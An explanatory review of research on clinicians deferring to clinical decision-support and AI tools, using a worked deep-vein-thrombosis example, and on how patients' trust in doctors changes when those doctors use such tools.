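# Clinician deference to decision-support tools: patient trust, compulsory use and accountability

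## What does it mean for a clinician to defer to a decision-support tool?

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. Only the clinician sees the output. PSNet's *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer on patient safety, dates the first such systems to more than forty years ago. They now range from pop-up warnings about drug allergies to AI systems that propose a diagnosis. Clinicians may follow the output or decide against it, and some are required to use it. What they do affects the accuracy of the decision and who is accountable for a mistake, and it may also change what the patient thinks of them.

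### A swollen calf

In an invented case, a man of sixty sees his GP with a sore left calf, two days after he slipped while moving furniture. The GP has to consider deep vein thrombosis (DVT), a clot in the deep veins of the leg, because a piece of the clot can break off and lodge in the lungs. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for the health service in England, tells doctors who suspect DVT to work out a Wells score. They add one point for each of nine features, such as active cancer or a previous DVT, and subtract two points if another diagnosis is at least as likely as a clot. A total of two or more means "DVT likely", and the patient should have an ultrasound scan, with the result within four hours if possible. A lower total means "DVT unlikely", and the patient should first have a blood test called D-dimer.

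A man's calf is tender along the deep veins and measures three centimetres more around than the other one. The practice software scores these signs at two points, displays "DVT likely" and prompts his GP to order a scan, but she thinks he has torn a muscle.

She might examine the leg again, decide from the evidence that a clot is a real possibility after all, and order the scan. Or she might still believe the muscle is torn and order the scan because the screen shows "likely". The second case is deference, which means adopting the tool's recommendation because the tool gave it, in place of one's own judgement. If she sends the man home without a scan, her decision is an override, meaning that she saw the recommendation and decided against it. An auditor who compared the prompt with the order could not tell whether the GP had deferred or been persuaded by the evidence, since she orders the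 scan in both cases. Rates of agreement between clinicians and tools are therefore a poor measure of deference.

She could also fill in the tenth item, which is still blank. If she thinks a torn muscle is at least as likely as a clot and enters that, the total drops to zero and the display changes to "DVT unlikely". This would not override the tool, because the rule includes her judgement as an item and gives it the same weight as two physical signs. Even a GP who had to obey the score could influence the result this way.

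Deference helps the GP's patients if the score is right about legs like this more often than she is. Automation bias is the harmful tendency to accept a tool's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The GP would show this bias if she sent the man for a scan because of the prompt when his record already held one from that morning showing clear veins. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research and cites an experiment in which even very experienced radiologists did much worse when a supposed AI product gave them wrong suggestions.

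A formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, quoted in full in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, covers two sorts of error. In a commission error the person acts on a wrong instruction, as when the GP orders the needless scan. In an omission error the person misses a problem because the system failed to flag it, as when no prompt appears and she never thinks of a clot. Omission errors may be harder to guard against. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, the effect is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal. People are also least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when their shift is ending. Even so, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011), in *Automation bias*, a systematic review, noted that most research found better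 overall performance with decision support, though that research often failed to recognise the new errors the tools can introduce.

### Kinds of tool, and ways of using them

The Wells score is a fixed rule. People chose its items and weights in advance, and a doctor can redo the sum on paper. According to PSNet, most existing decision support is of this type, including the warning that appears when a doctor prescribes a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. A predictive model turns a larger set of measurements into a probability, such as the chance that a patient will return to hospital soon after discharge. Developers increasingly build these models with machine learning, in which the computer derives the weights from past cases. The clinician then often has no practical way to check the calculation.

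Language-model assistants take questions in ordinary words and reply in prose. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians’ interactions with AI* (2026) describes a clinician typing a brief history into a consumer chatbot to confirm that a treatment plan is sound. The article also distinguishes general products such as ChatGPT from tools built on biomedical literature, such as OpenEvidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than the answer deserves and so encourages automation bias. The review calls this plausible but says the studies it identified had not tested it directly.

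A tool's output matters as much as its internal workings. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, distinguish descriptive from diagnostic support. Descriptive support marks or measures features, for example by highlighting a region of a retinal photograph, and leaves the interpretation to the doctor. Diagnostic support also proposes a diagnosis. Nystrom (2020), in *How Should Risks Posed by Decision Support Be Managed?*, similarly distinguished tools that sharpen a clinician's perception, as a microscope does, from tools that take over part of the task and shift the clinician's job to monitoring the output. A purely descriptive tool offers no diagnosis to defer to, but it can still draw the clinician's attention away from whatever it leaves unmarked.

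A clinician can use a tool sequentially, forming a judgement before seeing its output, or concurrently, seeing the output alongside the scan or the notes. Sequential use makes deference easier to study. If a GP writes "torn muscle" first and changes it to "DVT" after the prompt, the change is on record, whereas concurrent use leaves no first answer to compare. Some clinicians already work sequentially by choice. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study of trainee GPs in Germany, found that participants typically worked out their own diagnoses and then used a language model to check or challenge them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

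### How many clinicians use them

According to PSNet, by 2017 more than 90% of hospitals and 80% of clinics in the United States had electronic records with some form of decision support, in the broad sense of the term.

The American Medical Association (AMA) announced in *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. The figure comes from the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which ran in January and February 2026. Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question on use, 72% named at least one use and another 9% were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 81% includes both groups. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%. Only 17% used AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024.

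A 2026 international survey of rheumatology clinicians, *Artificial intelligence in rheumatology and paediatric rheumatology*, found a similar pattern. In that survey, 86.7% of respondents had used AI in practice or research, but only 9.8% had used it for assisted diagnosis and 6.1% for decision support. Both surveys rely on self-report, and neither figure measures how often a doctor who consults a tool follows it.

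### Degrees of compulsion

A doctor's freedom to ignore a tool can vary. The table sets out five levels of this freedom, using the example of the GP and the swollen calf.

| Degree | What the clinician must do | In the GP's surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Tool available | Nothing | She can open the score calculator if she wishes |
| Tool always running | Nothing, but the output appears unasked | The score comes up as she types her notes |
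| Mandate to consult | Use the tool, then decide freely | She must complete the score, but may still send the man home |
| Reason required for an override | Follow the output or record why not | She must type a reason before she can dismiss the prompt |
| Mandate to follow, strict form | Act on the output, or get permission not to | She must order the scan unless a senior colleague agrees otherwise |

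A mandate to follow is any rule under which clinicians must act on the tool's output, or may depart from it only with permission or a recorded reason. Requiring a reason is a weak mandate, because only clinicians who override the tool have to explain themselves. This requirement puts real pressure on a GP if the reason goes in a free-text box that a supervisor reads each week, but very little if the GP can pick "clinical judgement" as the first entry in a drop-down menu.

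A tool that always runs reaches every patient, even though clinicians are free to ignore its output. A voluntary calculator reaches only patients whose doctor thinks to open it. However, PSNet warns that excessive or poorly targeted alerts lead to alert fatigue, in which clinicians grow so used to warnings that the warnings lose their effect.

One guideline can contain several degrees of deference. NICE tells doctors to use the Wells score when they suspect DVT, which reads like a mandate to consult. Once a patient has finished the first months of treatment, it asks doctors only to "consider" a score for the risk of major bleeding. It also tells them not to rely solely on predictive risk tools when they assess the need for long-term anticoagulation (drugs that prevent clotting), which amounts to a warning against deference. Whether a sentence in a guideline binds a particular doctor depends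 on how her employer, her regulator and the courts treat it.

### Three kinds of accountability

Accountability means having to answer for a decision. Clinicians face three kinds, which people often confuse when they argue about mandates.

Liability is the legal kind of accountability, the duty to compensate a patient for harm. The second kind is sanction by an employer or a professional body. A hospital can discipline a doctor, and a regulator can restrict her practice, whether or not any patient sues. The third kind is the clinician's own sense that the decision was hers and that she would be responsible for a bad outcome. No institution controls this directly, though it may have the most effect on how carefully she looks at the leg.

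A mandate can change one kind of responsibility without changing the others. Suppose the clinic adopts a strict rule that patients with a low score and a negative D-dimer test do not get a scan. The GP is uneasy about one such patient but complies, and he turns out to have a clot. Her employer has no complaint, since she did what the rule required. A court may still ask whether a reasonable doctor would have sent him for a scan, and the clinic's rule need not settle that question. She may feel that the decision was not hers, or she may feel worse than if she had misjudged the case, because she set her doubts aside.

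A rule that GPs must consult the tool leaves the decision with them but creates a record of what the screen showed. This makes disagreeing with the tool riskier, because if a GP overrides its score and turns out to be wrong, a lawyer or manager can point to the prompt she ignored.

Doctors evidently care about legal liability. When the AMA asked physicians to rank seven regulatory actions by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their likelihood of adopting it, 31% put clear liability frameworks first, more than chose any other action. This shows a wish for clarity but doesn't show how liability affects their use of a tool. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites flight simulations in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced automation bias. If the same holds in a clinic, a mandate that weakened the GP's sense of responsibility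 could lose some of the accuracy it was meant to secure. However, general practice differs from a flight simulation, and the participants in those simulations were not required to follow the system.

### What "accurate" means

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test or tool separates the sick from the well. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the tool clears. GPnotebook, a reference site for doctors, gives the Wells criteria a sensitivity of 77–98% and a specificity of 38–58%.

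Suppose 1,000 people have a suspected clot in the leg, and 150 of them have one. With 90% sensitivity and 50% specificity, both within those ranges, the score labels 560 people "DVT likely", of whom 135, or about one in four, have a clot. It labels the other 440 "DVT unlikely", but 15 of them, or about 3%, have one. These error rates explain why NICE has doctors follow the score with a scan or a blood test instead of relying on it alone for the diagnosis. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If one point were enough for "likely", the score would miss fewer clots, but more people without a clot would have scans.

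The net accuracy gain from a tool is the number of errors it helps a clinician avoid minus the number it leads her to make. It cannot be determined from the tool's accuracy alone. If the prompts prevent 40 of a GP's mistakes over 1,000 patients but cause 15 new ones, the net gain is 25. Automation bias increases the number of new mistakes. Reflexive overriding reduces the number prevented, because a doctor who dismisses every prompt gets no help from the good ones.

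### How vignette experiments work

Most of what researchers know about patients' reactions comes from vignette experiments, in which people read or watch an invented consultation and rate it. *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, a guide to research on doctor–patient communication, calls the participants "analogue patients", who may be healthy and who imagine themselves in the patient's place. Researchers write several versions of the consultation that differ in one detail and randomly assign participants to them, so a difference in ratings too large to be due to chance must come from that detail.

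In a typical experiment, the first of two by Schaffernak and colleagues, the 489 people in the final sample each read about four visits to an eye doctor. For about a third of them, the doctor worked without AI. For the rest, the doctor had either descriptive or diagnostic support. After each story, they rated statements such as "I trust the medical decisions made in this situation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Trust averaged 5.37 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Willingness to follow the doctor's advice averaged 5.62 with descriptive support and 5.42 with diagnostic support, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

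This result supports the causal claim that the wording of the story lowered trust ratings by about a third of a point. Both averages were above the midpoint of 4, so readers on the whole still trusted the doctor. The result does not show that any given share of patients would walk out, seek a second opinion or leave a prescription unfilled. The lack of a difference in willingness also does not prove that advice carries equal weight in both versions of the story, and in the second experiment diagnostic support lowered willingness as well as trust.

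Even a clear difference in stated willingness may not translate into a difference in behaviour. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives reasons for this: stories simplify the situations they represent, and people's intentions predict their actions less well when the personal risk is high, as it is when their eyesight is threatened. A real patient could also question the doctor. The ratings may also depend on who gave them. Schaffernak and colleagues' participants had an average age of about 26, and most of those who worked were studying part-time at a German university. Real patients also include people who don't notice the software, whereas the researchers dropped 95 of the original 625 respondents for failing to report correctly how the doctor in the story had used AI. The broad pattern held when the researchers included them again.

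The stories left out what the AI had found and whether it matched the doctor's own view, and this matters more for the study of deference than the sample does. Participants rated a doctor who visibly used a tool, but they had to guess whether she would have decided the same without it.

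## Do patients think less of a doctor who uses a decision-support tool?

Early experiments suggested that they do. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, asked students to imagine being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or, in a second experiment, a possible deep vein thrombosis. The students read about a doctor who used no tool, an unspecified tool, or a tool from a prestigious medical centre. They then rated the visit on five criteria. The researchers were most interested in the ratings of the doctor's diagnostic ability.

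The doctor without a tool always scored highest for diagnostic ability, even when the tool had a prestigious name attached. The result held among 74 patients in a clinic waiting room and 131 third- and fourth-year medical students. In the students' version, some doctors followed the tool and others overrode it, treating the patient more or less aggressively than it recommended, and all of them ranked below the doctor who had no tool. If the students had objected only to deference, they should not have marked down the doctors who overrode the tool, though they may have done so for another reason, such as ignoring good advice.

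A ranking does not show how far apart the doctors were, but the news report *Patient respect drops when doctors diagnose with computer* (O'Reilly, 2013) put the gap in earlier research at about 10%, a noticeable but modest drop in confidence.

### Computers, or any kind of help

Victoria Shaffer, one of the 2007 researchers, led a study that tested whether patients dislike the computer or think less of any doctor who needs help. According to O'Reilly, 543 college students read stories in which the care was identical, but the doctor reached the diagnosis alone, with the electronic record's decision support, or by consulting a specialist. Students rated the doctor who used the software lower than the one who worked alone, by about the same margin as in earlier studies. They rated the doctor who consulted a specialist virtually the same as the one who worked alone.

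Needing help therefore did not by itself lower a doctor's standing. But the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the computer. A specialist brings expertise and shares responsibility for the answer, and students may have assumed that the software did neither. A doctor who looked something up in a textbook would have been a closer comparison.

Two further experiments by Shaffer's team looked at which people react most strongly. Attitudes to statistics were unrelated to the ratings. People with a stronger internal locus of control, the belief that their own actions determine their health, felt better about care without a tool and worse about care with one.

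Shaffer expected the penalty to be larger outside universities, because students had grown up with computers, unlike their parents and grandparents. Later studies with older participants do not clearly support this prediction.

### The same question with AI

The clearest recent evidence that people think less of doctors who use AI comes from Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*. In January 2025 they showed 1,276 US adults invented advertisements for family doctors, like those on billboards or social media. One group saw an advertisement that didn't mention AI. The other three groups saw one saying the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Participants rated the doctor from 1 to 5.

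| Average rating (1 to 5) | No mention of AI | AI for administration | AI for diagnosis | AI for treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.85 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.88 | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.61 |
| Empathy | 4.00 | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.72 |
| Willingness to make an appointment | 3.61 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 3.15 |

Every AI advertisement scored significantly below the plain one on every rating, but every average stayed above the midpoint of 3. Reis and colleagues call these effects relatively small. They report values of Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual answers) from 0.16, for the competence of a doctor with administrative AI, to 0.41, for willingness to see a doctor who used AI for treatment.

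People were less willing to see a doctor who used diagnostic AI than one described with no mention of AI (*d* = 0.40). If the answers followed a bell curve, a random person from the group that saw no mention of AI would be more willing than a random person from the diagnostic group about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The equivalent figure for the doctor's perceived competence is about 56%.

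People rated a doctor as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic even when she used AI for paperwork, which has no bearing on whether she can recognise a clot. The ratings did not differ significantly between the three uses of AI. Participants seem to have reacted to the mention of AI more than to what the doctor did with it. They might also have reacted to a doctor advertising her technology, but the experiment included no advertisement for another kind of equipment to test this.

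The same team had already found a similar reaction to written advice. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two studies in which a total of 2,280 people read identical medical information attributed to a human physician, an AI or both. Labelling the advice as coming from a physician with AI made people rate it as less reliable and less empathetic than labelling it as coming from a physician alone. People were also less willing to follow advice when they believed AI had helped to produce it.

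### When people know how good the tool is

The advertisements said that a doctor used AI but not how accurate the AI was. Two larger studies gave people that information, and both found that accuracy mattered a great deal.

Kühne, Jacobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Toward AI Usage in Patient Health Care*, surveyed 3,030 people in Germany. Each read two short descriptions of a municipal hospital that used AI to relieve its doctors, one about diagnosis and one about treatment. The researchers randomly varied how often the AI made wrong decisions compared with doctors, whether doctors could trace and monitor its workings, whether it decided alone, and what happened to costs. On a scale from 1 (fully in favour) to 7 (complete rejection), the average rating for diagnosis was 4.3, slightly on the negative side of neutral.

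Compared with an AI that was wrong as often as doctors, one that was wrong more often raised opposition by 0.78 points, and one that was wrong less often lowered it by 0.70. Opposition rose by 0.86 points if doctors could not trace the AI and nobody monitored it, and by 0.41 if it made decisions independently. Reliability explained the most variation in people's answers, up to 10.5%. The four features together explained at most about 17%, so people's answers differed mainly for reasons unrelated to the description of the hospital.

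Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to make six choices, each between two imagined visits for a rash. In every visit, a booth photographed the rash and an AI system gave an initial diagnosis. The visits varied at random in how well the AI performed, whether a clinician was present, who had approved or certified the system, and what data its developers had used.

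People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit when the AI outperformed specialists than when it performed worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence raised the likelihood by 18.4 points. Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added 11.1 points, as did certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known medical centre. Certification by the local hospital added 7.8 points.

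In these figures, the AI's performance has the largest effect, but only when the comparison starts from a bad tool. An AI as good as a general practitioner already gains 19.1 of the 32.5 points. Improving it from there to better than a specialist adds only about 13 more, less than the clinician's presence adds. If the software is already reasonably good, a patient choosing between visits might therefore care more about having a clinician in the room than about better software.

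The analysis estimated the average effect of each feature across all the others, and did not test whether people refused a very accurate AI when no clinician was there. It therefore doesn't show that patients accept AI only if a doctor is present, as the university's announcement suggests in its title, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*.

Every hospital in the German survey and every visit in the American experiment used AI, so neither study can show whether people think less of a doctor for using a tool. The studies show only which tools people prefer when one is used.

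Researchers sometimes confuse using a tool with following its advice. In Nurek and Kostopoulou (2023), *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids*, all 730 participants read about a doctor who used a tool, and they were more satisfied when the doctor took its advice than when the doctor did not. Kühne and colleagues say this study found that using a tool increased satisfaction with doctors, but it did not include a doctor who worked without one.

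Nurek and Kostopoulou show that few people want doctors to avoid decision-support software altogether. Before learning how the case turned out, 43% said that doctors should use it frequently, 17% said always and 6% said never. But someone who thinks doctors should use the software can still think less of an individual doctor who does.

### Patients who showed no clear penalty

*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with and without a tool by surveying current and former patients. In April 2019, 398 members of a patient panel at the University Medical Center Utrecht each read one of two stories. In the high-risk story, participants imagined being the parents of a baby in intensive care who might have sepsis. In the low-risk story, they imagined being a patient with rheumatoid arthritis. The doctor recommended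 a treatment either alone or with the support of an AI-based tool, and participants rated the doctor's competence, integrity and benevolence on a seven-point scale.

In the arthritis story, all three medians were 6.0 both with and without the tool. In the sepsis story, median competence was 5.8 without the tool and 5.6 with it, and median integrity was 6.3 without it and 6.0 with it. These differences could easily be due to chance.

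This is weaker evidence against a penalty than it looks. The sepsis story had only about 92 people in each group. If the true penalty were as large as the one Reis and colleagues found for trust in a doctor using diagnostic AI, a study of that size would detect it only about half the time. Both non-significant differences were also in the direction of a penalty.

Women who read the sepsis story rated the doctor with a tool significantly lower than the doctor without one, at 5.4 against 6.0 for competence and 5.8 against 6.5 for integrity. Men showed no significant difference. Zondag and colleagues suggest that women may be more averse to risk or more aware of gender bias in AI, but they tested neither idea. They checked five participant characteristics in each of two stories, and with that many comparisons some can look significant by chance. The study should be repeated with a larger sample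 before anyone bases policy on this result.

People tend to be relaxed about doctors using these tools when they discuss it openly. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* describes focus groups in which participants generally said that their opinion of a doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Some said it might improve, because using AI would show that the doctor was keeping up to date. Others said that their opinion came from years of dealing with the doctor in person. These comments are useful, but people do not always know what influences their opinions. Vignette ratings can reveal a reaction that participants would deny having, because they usually do not know what the researchers are comparing.

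### Tablets in African clinics

The most favourable evidence comes from a very different setting. *mHealth for Clinical Decision-Making in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Adepoju, Albersen and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 11 projects in seven countries that put decision support on mobile devices such as phones and tablets. The users were mostly nurses, midwives and community health workers, often with only a few years of training. In four of the projects, researchers reported that the tool created or improved trust between patients and health workers.

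In three of the projects, the reasons patients gave showed that they believed the device was passing on instructions from more specialised clinicians or larger hospitals, when it was running programmed protocols. They thought the health worker was consulting an expert, which Shaffer's students had also found acceptable. Their higher trust therefore does not show that patients accept software. It may have depended on the belief that a specialist was involved, in which case a clear explanation of the tablet could reduce it.

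Patients took paper guidelines as a sign that the health worker lacked knowledge, but did not think less of health workers who used the electronic device. This complicates the idea that people object only to computers. Patients' reactions seem to depend on what they infer about the health worker from the tool, which can differ between a village clinic and a suburban American surgery.

The tools also prompted health workers to carry out steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as parts of the physical examination, and patients felt better attended to as a result. A tool that makes a nurse more thorough may therefore improve patients' opinion of her, even if they dislike the tablet. Vignette experiments miss this effect because they hold the care constant.

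Adepoju and colleagues call the evidence on relationships inconclusive and say that the effects could be "purely psychological and inflated". Most of the projects they reviewed were small pilot studies of whether the tool was usable, and they did not grade the quality of the projects.

### Why a tool might lower a doctor's standing

Arkes and colleagues suggested that patients see the use of a tool as a sign of lower ability. Before running their study, Zondag and colleagues asked physicians in Utrecht what they expected, and some feared that using a tool could make a doctor seem dependent on it and less professional.

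The simplest version of the idea is that good doctors do not need help. Shaffer's team tested this with a doctor who consulted a specialist, and the results did not support it. Patients may instead think that discussing a case with a colleague takes skill but reading an answer off a screen does not. None of these studies tested this narrower version, and it would not easily explain why people also marked down a doctor for using AI in administration.

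Another proposed cause is uniqueness neglect, a patient's belief that a machine will ignore what is particular to him. He might accept that software is right about most swollen calves but doubt that it will consider the details of his own. *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making*, a survey of adults in Saudi Arabia, credits the idea to Longoni and colleagues, who argued that it is the main reason patients resist medical advice from AI. Their argument concerns advice that comes directly from AI. The worry should be weaker when a doctor uses a tool, because she can notice what it misses. Nurek and Kostopoulou cite research showing that people do prefer an AI that advises to one that makes the decision.

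Among the researchers whose studies are described here, Kühne and colleagues came closest to measuring this worry. They asked people how likely they were to receive a diagnosis suited to them and their personal characteristics. People rated this 0.35 points less likely on a seven-point scale when the AI decided alone, which fits uniqueness neglect. But they also rated it 0.27 points less likely when the AI doubled the hospital's costs, and 0.74 points less likely when it made more mistakes than doctors. Higher costs have no obvious bearing on whether an AI detects what is unusual about a patient. The researchers concluded that people form one general attitude to the AI and answer every question in line with it. If so, a low score for personal care may result from disliking the AI rather than cause it.

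The third suggestion is that the tool takes the doctor's attention away from the patient. Shaffer offered this as a guess when she discussed her results with O'Reilly, saying that "the doctor's focus seems to be elsewhere". Her experiment did not vary how much attention the doctor paid. Some nurses in one of the African projects, who used a tablet to manage patients with high blood pressure, reported missing nonverbal cues while they concentrated on the screen. Their reports are evidence that the problem can occur, but not that it explains the ratings.

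The experiments give mixed evidence on whether patients think a doctor who uses a tool is less attentive to them. Reis and colleagues found lower ratings for empathy, but their participants saw only an advertisement, not a consultation in which a doctor could look away. Zondag and colleagues measured benevolence, including whether the doctor cares about the patient as a person, and found no significant difference in either story. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 93% of respondents said it was important to be treated as a person. But 48% also thought that AI should check doctors' judgement, and only 20% disagreed, so many evidently didn't see the two as incompatible.

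If attention is the problem, it is the easiest of the three to fix. In 2013 Kaiser Permanente, a large American health provider, was already advising its staff to let patients see the screen, make eye contact and explain what they were doing with the computer. An experiment could compare a doctor who does these things with one who types in silence, where both use the same tool and reach the same diagnosis.

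### Why the results differ

The format of the study probably explains some of the disagreement. A person who sees an advertisement knows almost nothing else about the doctor, so one line about AI can strongly affect their opinion. A written consultation also shows how the doctor talks to the patient, and a real patient may have known the doctor for years. But format cannot explain all of the disagreement, because among the studies that used written consultations, Arkes and colleagues and Shaffer's team found penalties and Zondag and colleagues found no clear one.

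The samples differ as well. Students are easy to recruit, but many rarely see a doctor. The Utrecht participants were about 60 on average, had all been patients at the hospital, and had volunteered to help with its research. They rated their imagined doctors very highly with or without a tool. But the 74 people in the 2007 waiting-room study were also patients, and they ranked the unaided doctor highest.

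Illness does not seem to shift opinions of medical AI in a consistent direction. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* reports that 56% of patients in very poor health had negative views of AI in medicine, compared with about 7% of those in very good health. In the German survey, people who rated their health as worse than average were less critical than others of AI that made decisions independently. A study of healthy volunteers could therefore overstate or understate how ill people would react.

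Some evidence suggests that the penalty could disappear once patients know that the tool is accurate. *Diverse patients’ attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (Robertson, Woods and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,675 responses in which some people learned that the AI was more accurate than a human. According to Bracic and colleagues, people were substantially more likely to choose the AI when they knew it was accurate or when their primary care clinician nudged them towards it.

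An older experiment by Pezzo and Pezzo, described by Nurek and Kostopoulou, is less encouraging. Psychology students read about a tool that was correct more often than doctors in general. They rated the quality of a doctor's correct decision lower when the doctor had followed the tool than when the story mentioned no tool. The students apparently gave the tool some of the credit, and they also gave it some of the blame when the diagnosis was wrong. If this holds more widely, better software would make patients happier for doctors to use a tool, but doctors would still get less credit for correct diagnoses. One experiment with undergraduates is not enough to establish that, and it would be worth repeating with patients and a current AI system.

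The penalty might also depend on when people were asked. Arkes and colleagues wrote about a computer program years before most people had used a chatbot, and Zondag and colleagues collected their answers in 2019. The 2025 advertisements still produced a penalty, so familiarity with AI has not removed it. It is harder to say whether the penalty has shrunk, because these teams used different stories, scales and samples.

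None of these experiments recorded what patients did after seeing a doctor, but one other study came closer to measuring a choice with consequences. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes research by Longoni and Bonezzi in which 26% of people signed up for a diagnosis by AI and 40% for one by a human provider. However, this research compared AI with a human provider, not a doctor who uses a tool with one who doesn't.

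The African projects involved real patients. In Nigeria, satisfaction among women receiving antenatal care rose after health workers began using a decision-support app. In two of the other projects, more people were reportedly willing to see health workers who had the tools. The Nigerian researchers compared the clinics before and after the app was introduced, so something else that improved over the same months may have raised satisfaction.

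## Does it matter to patients how far the doctor relies on the tool?

Patients react to how a doctor uses a tool as well as to whether she uses one. In two German experiments, people trusted a doctor less when software suggested a diagnosis to her, but the second found no clear loss of trust if she gave her own opinion before seeing the suggestion. An American experiment found little difference between moderate and extensive use of AI, because most of the drop in trust came with any use. When people can see that a doctor and her software disagree, their reaction depends on which one recommends more testing.

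### When the software suggests a diagnosis

Schaffernak and colleagues preregistered both German experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. The four imagined visits to the eye doctor were a screening for diabetic damage to the retina, an emergency with a detached retina, a prediction of health risks from retinal images, and a follow-up for glaucoma. Each participant's doctor worked the same way at all four visits, so no participant could compare a doctor who used AI with one who didn't.

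In the first experiment, trust in the doctor's decisions scored 5.28 without AI, 5.37 with descriptive support (software that marked up the image) and 5.00 with diagnostic support (software that also proposed a diagnosis). Ratings of the doctor's own trustworthiness followed the same pattern, at 5.33, 5.40 and 4.93. On both measures, diagnostic support scored significantly lower than the other two conditions, by 0.3 to 0.5 points, and those two did not differ significantly from each other.

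Uniqueness neglect, the worry about being treated as a standard case, averaged 3.24 with diagnostic support, compared with 2.96 without AI and 2.93 with descriptive support. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers included the people they had excluded for misremembering how the doctor used AI, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the fall in trust.

The glaucoma visit received lower ratings than the others whatever the doctor did. But the effect of diagnostic support did not vary significantly between the four visits, even though one was an emergency and another a routine screening.

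### When the doctor gives her opinion first

The second experiment had 570 participants, most of them from the same pool of part-time students, and compared sequential with concurrent use. In the sequential versions, the doctor also told the patient her own assessment before she looked at the AI's output.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Trust in the decisions | Trustworthiness of the doctor | Worry about being treated as a standard case | Willingness to follow the advice |
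|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.28 | 2.93 | 5.54 |
| Descriptive, concurrent | 5.51 | 5.51 | 2.79 | 5.89 |
| Descriptive, sequential | 5.54 | 5.51 | 2.89 | 5.84 |
| Diagnostic, concurrent | 4.87 | 4.86 | 3.46 | 5.38 |
| Diagnostic, sequential | 5.35 | 5.36 | 3.07 | 5.67 |

When the doctor looked at everything together, trust was 0.64 points lower with diagnostic than with descriptive support. When she judged first, the gap shrank to 0.19 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust was slightly higher for a doctor who judged first and then consulted a diagnostic tool than for a doctor with no AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

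Announcing her opinion early raised trust in the doctor only when the software proposed an answer that could have swayed her. With descriptive support, the order made almost no difference. If participants simply liked a doctor who announced her opinion early, trust should have risen in both cases. This difference is the best evidence from the experiment that they cared whether her judgement was independent.

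Both versions of descriptive support also scored significantly higher on trust than no AI. This result needs replicating because the first experiment found no such advantage, but it suggests that people do not generally dislike doctors who use AI.

The effect on people's stated willingness to follow the doctor's advice was weaker. The first experiment found no significant difference. In the second, willingness was significantly lower with concurrent diagnostic support than with either version of descriptive support, but not significantly lower than with an unaided doctor. The evidence that judging first reduced the gap in willingness fell just short of significance (*P* = .07).

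Schaffernak and colleagues suggest one reason for the weak effect. Every story ended with a worrying finding and a recommendation to act, and people may follow such advice to be on the safe side even if they doubt the doctor. They might be less compliant if a doctor they doubted told them nothing was wrong.

The researchers had predicted the low ratings for concurrent diagnostic support, but they had made no prediction about the combined effect of type and timing. They also excluded 280 of the original 850 respondents, including 108 who had misremembered whether the doctor gave her own opinion first. The pattern held when the researchers put back everyone who had failed such memory checks, so the exclusions probably did not create it. But if that many people miss the order in a short written story, some real patients will miss it too unless the doctor makes it obvious.

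### What participants wrote

Participants in the two experiments also wrote 2,607 comments, which suggest some reasons why the order affected their ratings. Many feared that doctors would rely too much on the AI. One imagined a stressed doctor relaying its recommendation just to get through the day's work. Others wanted the doctor to use AI as a second opinion, and one asked that the doctor "not be primed by the AI's suggestion".

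Participants in the first experiment brought up the order unprompted, and the researchers then tested it in the second. The second experiment's comments on order are weaker evidence, because participants whose doctor used AI wrote them after answering a question about whether she had given her opinion first, which may have prompted them to mention it.

Schaffernak and colleagues infer two separate worries from the comments. People expected an AI's diagnosis to be worse than a doctor's, and they expected a wrong diagnosis to do more damage than a wrong highlight on an image because it would influence the doctor more directly. The experiment was not designed to test either worry, so both explanations remain unconfirmed.

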